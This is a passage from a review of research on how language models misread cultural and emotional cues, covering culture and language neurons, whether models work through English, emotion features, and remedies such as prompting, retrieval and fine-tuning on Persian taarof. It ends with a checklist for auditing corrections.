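where b is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person. A damaged model that picks people at random has b = 0.5 and therefore a perfect score of 0, even if it never answers "unknown". Llama also lost ten points of general accuracy, so some of the improvement may be damage.

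The neurons differed between languages. Of the 500 most important neurons for each language, English and Chinese shared 31% in Llama, while Chinese and Filipino shared 12%. In Olmo, Chinese and Filipino shared 7%. These overlaps are far above chance, since the models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, but someone who found the bias neurons in English would miss most of the Filipino ones.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to a culture rather than its language. They took texts from six cultures, including proverbs, survey answers, irony and examples of politeness, and measured how often each neuron was active for each culture. After scaling these rates to add up to 1, they calculated the entropy:

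H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the scaled rate for culture k. A neuron that is active only for Persian texts has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active for all six has an entropy of log 6, or about 1.79. The researchers called the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy culture neurons. They found language neurons in the same way from Wikipedia, and on average 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also neurons for the matching language.

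That percentage depends on the cutoff. A neuron that just missed the lowest 1% for Persian Wikipedia would count as purely cultural. Wikipedia also differs from proverbs and poems in genre, so some "culture" neurons may respond to informal or literary writing.

In the ablations, switching off one culture's neurons made the models worse at predicting text from that culture but barely affected their predictions for other cultures. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But predicting Persian text is very different from understanding a Persian speaker. An easy test would be to switch off the Persian neurons and rerun TaarofBench on scenarios where taarof is expected and scenarios where it isn't. If the model did worse only where taarof is expected, that would suggest the neurons are involved in how it handles the custom.

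### Do models work through English?

English dominates most training data, so many people suspect that a model translates other languages into English internally and works from the translation. If so, it could lose any meaning that English lacks.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reported the first careful test. The researchers applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English. A model normally turns activations into a prediction of the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this final step to earlier layers to show what token each would predict.

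In one prompt, the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the middle layers, the lens showed the English word "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. When the largest model, with 80 layers, translated into Chinese, the lens showed nothing sensible in the first 40 layers. English dominated in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated in the last ten.

Wendler and colleagues suggested that Llama-2 works with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English, because the lens cannot turn most of the content of the middle layers into words.

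In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argued for a stronger role for English. They had four models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training. Nouns and verbs usually passed through English, but small grammatical words seldom did in Llama and Aya.

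They also steered sentences towards topics such as animals by adding a direction calculated from example sentences. Directions from English examples worked better than directions from the language the model was writing in. This is causal evidence, but the result could also arise because the models learned English best, so English examples give a cleaner direction for the same shared concept.

### A shared space without English

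Later experiments varied the training data, which is a better test of whether English is necessary. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They broke the activations into features and measured how evenly each was active across languages, using the same entropy formula as for the culture neurons. Features in the early and late layers tended to be language-specific, while those in the middle layers were largely shared.

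The team then trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. It had the same shared middle layers, so English can't be what creates the shared space, at least in models this small (about 178 million parameters). Harrasse and colleagues accept that models trained mostly on English may still lean towards it.

Other languages can have the same effect. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes earlier work in which models trained heavily on Japanese defaulted to Japanese in their middle layers. In *Double Trouble* (2026), adding a second language to a model's training shifted its English concepts, such as "wedding dress", more than English-only models differed from one another. I think most models have a shared space, and the languages with the most training text shape it most. For most commercial models, that language is English.

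Some current systems also use English visibly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that often translated a task into English before planning. When told to reason in the task's own language, they complied less than 1% of the time. Removing the translation tool made the agents' actions less consistent across languages, especially for the models that had relied on it most. An agent that first translates the guest's message as "I'll try" then plans from that English sentence, so an auditor can look for the misreading in the agent's log without examining the network's internals.

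### What happens to a feeling English has no word for

Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that have a one-token English translation, and Schut and colleagues looked for English equivalents, so their studies provide little evidence about the most interesting words, those without an exact English equivalent. One example is the Indonesian "malu", which "shame" and "embarrassment" translate only in part.

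The competing accounts make different predictions about it:

- If a model simply translates into English, "malu" becomes "shame" or "embarrassment" in the middle layers. A probe there could not tell malu from ordinary shame.
- If the model has concepts that lean towards English, malu has its own pattern, but one close to shame. A probe could separate the two, yet the model would tend to treat malu as it treats shame, for example as something to overcome.
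- If the shared space doesn't depend on English, malu is a combination of features such as embarrassment, respect and family. How good the combination is depends on how much Indonesian the model has learned from.

Barkin's chatbots probably don't simply translate malu into "embarrassment" internally, because they could hardly have defined the word's social side if they did. Either a lean towards English or too few Indonesian conversations in the training data could explain why they didn't use that knowledge in their advice.

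Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by training small models, like those of Harrasse and colleagues, on the same Indonesian text with increasing amounts of English. If the cause is a lean towards English, the models trained on more English should be worse at telling malu from shame. If the cause is too little Indonesian, the extra English should make little difference.

English can also affect the wording of an answer after the model has understood the question. CALQUE, Nakai and colleagues' test for English constructions carried over into other languages, measures only the wording. English-centred models from different developers had difficulty with the same sentence pairs, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84. Their correlations with models focused on other languages were only 0.36 to 0.64. Similar training data is a likely reason. English-sounding Japanese is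 weak evidence of a misreading, because the English influence could enter in the final layers, where the model chooses its words.

### Emotion features shared by English and Chinese

Language models have internal features for emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found them in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they can influence what the model does. This finding concerns how the network handles concepts and does not mean that it feels anything. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found emotion directions in nine small models, usually clearest around the middle layers. Steering changed the emotion of the text in 37 of 40 scenarios, according to a separate classifier. In Qwen, a Chinese model family, steering also produced Chinese words with matching meanings,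 so emotion in one language was linked to emotion in another, not necessarily through English.

The best evidence on whether such features are shared comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. For each of 26 emotions, they gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B up to ten associated words in English, such as "joyful" for joy, and up to ten in Chinese, and recorded which features the words activated. They then used the features common to both languages to predict how people had rated 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words for valence and arousal.

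The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as all the models' features together, and much better than features that no emotion word had activated. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. A predictor built on one language's ratings also worked in the other, though less accurately.

These "emotion features" are less specific to emotion than their name suggests. In Gemma, the English emotion words activated 8,249 of the roughly 16,000 available features, about half, so many of them must also respond to other things. Comparing them with features activated by equally common words for food or furniture would have been a stricter test.

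The steering test gave stronger evidence. The researchers asked the models to write sentences from 400 neutral words, such as "conduct", while adding the features for one of six basic emotions. As they increased the steering strength, a separate classifier detected more of the intended emotion. Gemma also praised a moving painting, but called it an insult when steered towards anger. This shows that some of these features can cause emotional language. But the team built separate steering vectors for English and Chinese, so the test did not show that the shared features alone would work in both languages.

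Models have emotion features that match people's ratings, yet they do badly on CEDAR and can take a Punjabi aunt's sarcasm as a welcome. I think both results are right, because they concern different abilities. Wu and colleagues tested single words, and a model can rate "embarrassment" as unpleasant without any information about when people feel it. Predicting that a Japanese speaker would be embarrassed by a kiss on the cheek requires connecting a situation to the emotion, and that connection varies between cultures. Valence and arousal are also coarse measures. English and Chinese both have plenty of training text, so the study gives no reason to expect equally good features in Punjabi or Malayalam.

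Japanese speakers labelled a CEDAR scenario about a kiss as embarrassment, while a model labelled it as happiness. A researcher could check whether the model's embarrassment features were active while it read the story. If they were, something later in the network overrode them, and strengthening them should correct the answer. If they weren't, the model never connected the kiss with embarrassment and would need to learn that connection from Japanese speakers.

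## Correcting the bias and checking the correction

An auditor who has found a misreading can rarely retrain the model from scratch, but other remedies are available. Changing the prompt takes almost no effort. Adding examples or background knowledge takes a little more, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) needs data, computing power and usually access to the weights. It makes sense to try the remedies in that order and to check whether each one causes new errors elsewhere.

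### Prompt language and country cues

An obvious first step is to prompt the model in the culture's language. This worked well for Persian taarof. When Sadr and colleagues translated their role plays into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on scenarios that call for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. The gains were 33 points for GPT-4o, 25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 13 for Llama 3 and 11 for Dorna. All five models date from 2024. GPT-4 scored the replies and may overrate those in Persian, but that is unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points.

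On other tests, prompting in the local language made results worse. *CULEMO*, which tests models on how people in six countries would feel in everyday situations, compared English and local-language prompts that named the country. Across 11 models and five countries, English did better in 35 of the 55 comparisons, worse in 13 and equally well in 7. Spanish was the exception, doing better than English for seven of the 11 models.

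Dai and colleagues varied the language of the prompt (apparently the instructions and the list of emotions) separately from the language of CEDAR's stories. On Japanese stories with pictures, Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, scored 30.46% with Japanese prompts and 44.14% with English ones. It scored 39.30% with Arabic prompts, so the dominance of English in training can't be the whole explanation, and something about the Japanese prompts must have lowered the score.

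Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ArtECulture*, asked English, Chinese and Arabic speakers which emotion they perceived in each of 6,792 artworks, and had models predict each group's majority answer. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, did 11 points better at predicting Chinese speakers' answers when prompted in English than in Chinese. It predicted Arabic speakers' answers equally well with English and Arabic prompts.

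| Task | Model | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to taarof | DeepSeek V3 | 68.6% | 36.6% |
| Feelings in everyday situations, Mexico | GPT-4 | 65% | 64% |
| Feelings in everyday situations, Ethiopia | GPT-4 | 29% | 54% |
| Feelings in illustrated stories, Japanese | Gemma 3 27B | 30.5% | 44.1% |
| Feelings about art, Arabic speakers | Qwen3.6-27B | 38.0% | 37.9% |
| Feelings about art, Chinese speakers | Qwen3.6-27B | 38.7% | 49.6% |

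English isn't always better on tasks other than taarof either. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally specific tasks in 14 languages, translating the questions into English lowered accuracy by about eight points, to 36.4%.

Nobody seems to have tested why these results conflict, so the following explanations are guesses. A model's competence in the language probably matters. GPT-4 lost 25 points when the questions about Ethiopia were in Amharic, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 51% in both languages, so GPT-4's score may have dropped because it handles Amharic poorly.

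The effect probably also depends on which part of the prompt is translated. A Persian taxi driver's offer is a stock phrase, and a model may have seen many Iranians politely refuse it. The English version, "Be my guest this time," has no such history, so translating the scenario into Persian restores that clue. CEDAR's stories were already in Japanese, so Japanese instructions added little. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), changing only the language of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a question) made little difference.

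The kind of answer requested may matter too. A model that replies to the driver in Persian can draw on how Persian speakers reply. Choosing one emotion from a list depends more on following instructions, which models may have learned mostly from English examples.

Dai and colleagues suggest instead that a matching prompt language brings out stereotypes about the culture. This is possible, but a model relying on a stereotype of Japan would presumably answer "embarrassment" too often, and CEDAR's models chose it too rarely. An auditor could test the explanations by translating only the driver's words, then only the instructions, and then everything except the reply.

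Changing the prompt language can also change a model's score even when its cultural knowledge stays the same. In their study of social emotions, Bhattacharyya and colleagues prompted Latin American personas in Spanish and American personas in English. When they switched the Latin American prompts to English, all six models came closer to the human findings, by 1 to 4 points on a scale from −9 to +9. The researchers conclude that the models' knowledge of Latin Americans is better represented in English.

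But about a third of the total gain came from a single finding, that Latin Americans are more expressive overall. Hu and colleagues found that English prompts raised models' ratings of both excited and calm states. If English inflates ratings in general, Latin American personas will seem more expressive when they answer in English. This inflation would not explain the rest of the gain as easily.

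Naming the country is even simpler than translating the prompt, but it is no more reliable. In CULEMO's English prompts, it raised GPT-4's accuracy by six points for Ethiopia and not at all for the Emirates. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell by 5 to 21 points for every country except the United States. (The text of *CULEMO* reports a 21% improvement for GPT-4 in Hindi, but its tables give 41% without the country's name and 40% with it.) In the taarof scenarios, removing "in Iran" barely affected the larger models but lowered Llama 3's score by about 12 points.

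Surveys of cultural values also give mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), naming the country brought seven of eight models closer overall to the values of the six countries tested, but it worked less well than expected for France. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that naming the United States or China reduced the distance between the models' answers and that country's values by 18.7% in English and 4.9% in Chinese.

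Cultural cues can also make answers more stereotypical. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that English prompts naming the culture led to more stereotypical answers than prompts in the local language that didn't name it.

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compares two ways of getting culturally adapted advice. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were given 600 questions from an online advice forum. They answered either in another language, followed by translation into English, or in English as a "native speaker" of that language. The persona answers used more words associated with warmth and belonging, but a model judge found them less attentive to the other person's feelings. The persona answers also recommended confrontation more often.

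In one case, the asker's boyfriend met every criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, its suggested answer included the hope that he would not hear the feedback as an attack. When it wrote in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. The two methods differ, but Won and Hu did not ask Koreans what they would say, so it isn't clear which is better.

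Auditors therefore have to test prompts for each task and model. The simplest design compares four versions of the prompt, in English and in the local language, each with and without the country's name. The auditor should pick the best version on one set of messages and measure it on another, because the version with the highest of four noisy scores will usually look better than it is.

### Examples and retrieved knowledge

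The next remedy is few-shot prompting, which means putting worked examples in the prompt. Sadr and colleagues gave 12 examples to Llama 3, one for each topic in their test. Its score on scenarios that call for taarof rose from 37.2% to 57.6% without further training.

They take this as evidence that the model already had some knowledge of taarof that the examples activated. But the model may instead have picked up a crude rule from the examples, such as "refuse first". They report the gain only for scenarios that call for taarof, where both explanations predict an improvement. Testing the model on scenarios in which refusing is rude would help distinguish between the two.

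A dozen examples can't cover thousands of cultural associations, so Chen and colleagues built a knowledge base that a model can consult. A picture of a person alone under the moon, for instance, made Chinese viewers sad and English and Arabic viewers content. The system works in four steps:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash lists the things visible in each training picture, such as a full moon or a crane.
2. For each of these, a program finds the emotion that viewers from each culture most often reported for pictures containing it.
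3. Gemini writes reasons for the association. Two other models try to recover the emotion from the reasons alone, and native speakers review the entries on which either model fails.
4. Given a new picture, the model being tested lists what it sees, receives the matching entries and predicts the emotion.

All 16 models improved, by 4 to 15 points overall. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rose from 49.9% to 56.6%. Fine-tuning the 11 open models on the same training pictures raised their scores by 18 to 33 points. The team also tested Qwen3.6-27B with random entries and with entries from the wrong culture.

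| Help given to Qwen3.6-27B | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Random entries | 57.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| Entries from another culture | 54.9% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| Matching entries | 58.8% | 63.9% | 44.2% |
| Fine-tuning instead | 67.2% | 76.9% | 61.6% |

Matching entries added 25 points for Chinese viewers, but random ones added 16. Chen and colleagues explain that entries of any kind push the model towards the emotions common in this benchmark. Only the remaining nine points depended on finding the right entries, so a developer who skipped the random condition would have greatly overestimated how much cultural knowledge the system supplied.

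The team then tried both remedies on CEDAR's illustrated stories, which were new to the model. Retrieval raised Qwen's accuracy from 13.8% to 23.3% in Chinese and from 27.8% to 36.3% in Arabic, but lowered it from 44.5% to 37.5% in English. Poorly matched entries may have added only noise in English, where the model was already fairly accurate. Even the improved Chinese score is below the 27% a program would get by always answering "contentment".

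Fine-tuning did better, with 49.8% in English, 39.3% in Chinese and 38.5% in Arabic, so its gains extended beyond the benchmark used for training. But it made the models' explanations worse. Their average length fell from 30.5 words to 15.1, and some became generic, with remarks such as that the rocks and trees are very detailed. Native speakers compared Qwen's explanations for 100 pictures before and after fine-tuning. They preferred the original explanation 59% of the time in English, 76% in Chinese and 68% in Arabic, and the fine-tuned one 13% to 26% of the time.

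Chinese and Arabic speakers somewhat preferred the explanations generated with retrieval to the original ones. A product that only needs an emotion label might therefore use fine-tuning, while one that has to explain or discuss the emotion might do better with retrieval.

### Fine-tuning on taarof

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on approved replies, much as instruction tuning does, but on a narrower subject. This makes the approved replies more probable, but the training includes no bad replies marked as bad.

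Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt x, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. As *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) explains, it trains the language model directly on these preferences, without the separate reward model that other preference training uses. It lowers

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x)) − log(p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x))])

Here p is the probability the model gives a reply, p₀ is that probability before training, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting behaviour. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In the taxi driver example, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to say "Please, let me pay", and preference optimisation also teaches it not to say "That's very kind, thank you!"

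Sadr and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3 8B. They split their 450 scenarios into 345 for training and 105 for testing, and kept all variants of a scenario in the same set. The training replies came from the five models they had tested and from GPT-4. Judging by the percentages they report, 78 of the test scenarios called for taarof and 27 did not.

| Llama 3 8B on the test scenarios | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
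|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After preference optimisation | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The improvements of 21.8% and 42.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points, and they apply only to scenarios that call for taarof. In relative terms, the scores rose by 59% and 114%.

The model doesn't seem to have learned to refuse everything, since its scores also rose where taarof was out of place. But there were only 27 such scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval for the 70.4% score runs from about 52% to 84%, so a modest drop in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Because the scenarios are set in Iran, the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would turn down coffee from an American boss.

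After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 93.5% on the training scenarios that call for taarof but only 59.0% on the test scenarios, so much of what it learned was specific to the training scenarios. After preference optimisation, it scored higher in testing (79.5%) than in training (68.4%). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because supervised fine-tuning went through its data ten times and preference optimisation only three.

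The 79.5% is close to the 81.8% that native speakers scored on a smaller set of scenarios. But GPT-4 both wrote some of the training replies and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4 accepts as taarof. In one scenario, a friend at a cinema offers to buy the popcorn. The trained model refuses and insists on paying, as custom requires, but adds, "You're a guest in our home". GPT-4 accepted this reply, though an Iranian would probably find it odd because the conversation takes place at a cinema.

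Some of the target behaviour is questionable. In another scenario, a boss suggests sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The expected reply avoids direct requests and at first holds back personal preferences such as dietary needs. The fine-tuned model said it would choose a sushi restaurant without seafood, and the paper counts this as a failure. In a real assistant, it would be safer to err by mentioning the allergy.

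### When a correction goes too far

In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes a Persian-language assistant to stop it from taking ritual offers literally. An auditor tests the assistant before and after fine-tuning on 100 ritual offers, which it should at first refuse, and 100 sincere offers, which it should accept.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual offers handled correctly | 40% | 80% |
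| Sincere offers handled correctly | 90% | 45% |
| Overall, if 70% of offers are ritual | 55% | 69.5% |
| Overall, if 20% of offers are ritual | 80% | 52% |

The target score has doubled, but the correction helps only if more than about 53% of the offers are ritual. It would look like a clear success on a test with TaarofBench's intended mix, in which 70% of scenarios call for taarof. If only one offer in five is ritual in actual use, the correction has made the assistant much worse.

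After the correction, the assistant refused offers more often but was no better at telling ritual offers from sincere ones. Before it, the assistant refused 40% of ritual offers and 10% of sincere ones, a difference of 30 points. Afterwards it refused 80% of ritual offers and 55% of sincere ones, a difference of 25 points.

*The Culture Within* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fine-tuned to answer questions about a country's norms from its name alone. Accuracy on countries in the training data rose by 11.8, 10.0 and 4.5 points, but the models' rate of resisting false norms stated in the prompt fell to 5.7%, 4.0% and 15.3%. Such a model might know that Iranians refuse a first offer, yet accept a user's claim that they don't.

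Adding examples with false norms to the training data made the models more resistant to such norms, even for countries they had not trained on. The drawback of this second correction was that the models then scored 5 to 7 points below the untrained versions when the stated norm was true.

Training can also replace understanding with a stereotype. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six fairly small models on answers to the World Values Survey. The match with real respondents improved by up to 11.9 points, but the models began to give nearly the same answers for people from different countries. On a measure of how much answers differ between countries, people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

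Some narrowing is to be expected, because the best guess about a stranger is often the most common answer, and good guesses raise the alignment score. But if a model's answers hardly change from country to country, it has learned little about how countries differ. The study is about values, so it doesn't show that training on emotions would have the same effect.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "whack-a-mole" effect, in which reducing bias for one cultural group left a different group with the worst results. The paper reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to correct its portrayal of Chinese personas failed on those personas and improved American ones most. An auditor who measured only the target group would have missed the gains and losses in other groups.

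### An acceptance checklist

Before accepting a correction, the auditor should set a minimum gain on the target and a maximum loss on everything else, and then do the following.

1. Test on new items. Native speakers should write them after the correction is final, and none should be a variant of a training item or of an example in the prompt. A score far below the training score means that the model has mostly learned the training items.
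2. Use in-group raters who had no part in making the correction. They should see the old and new outputs in random order, without knowing which is which. A model judge can handle larger numbers once its ratings agree with theirs.
3. Include control cases in which the old behaviour was right, such as sincere offers, real praise and the same request from someone in another culture. Some should involve safety, like the seafood allergy. With 200 controls and a score of 90%, the margin of error is about four points.
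4. Read the replies, summaries and translations as well as scoring the labels. *AlignCultura* (2026) lists useful faults to count: stereotyping, treating a varied culture as uniform, evasive answers and norms applied in the wrong culture. For stories, the auditor can delete names, foods and other cultural markers and compare what is left. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) found that stories for different nationalities became more alike after this step, which suggests that the models were reusing the same plots.
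5. Repeat the whole test after every update to the model, the prompt or the knowledge base. In CULEMO's English prompts, naming the country cost Llama 3.1 8B at most four points and Llama 3.2 3B as many as 21, so a prompt that is harmless with one model may do damage with the next. Some items should stay private, so that later models cannot learn them in training.
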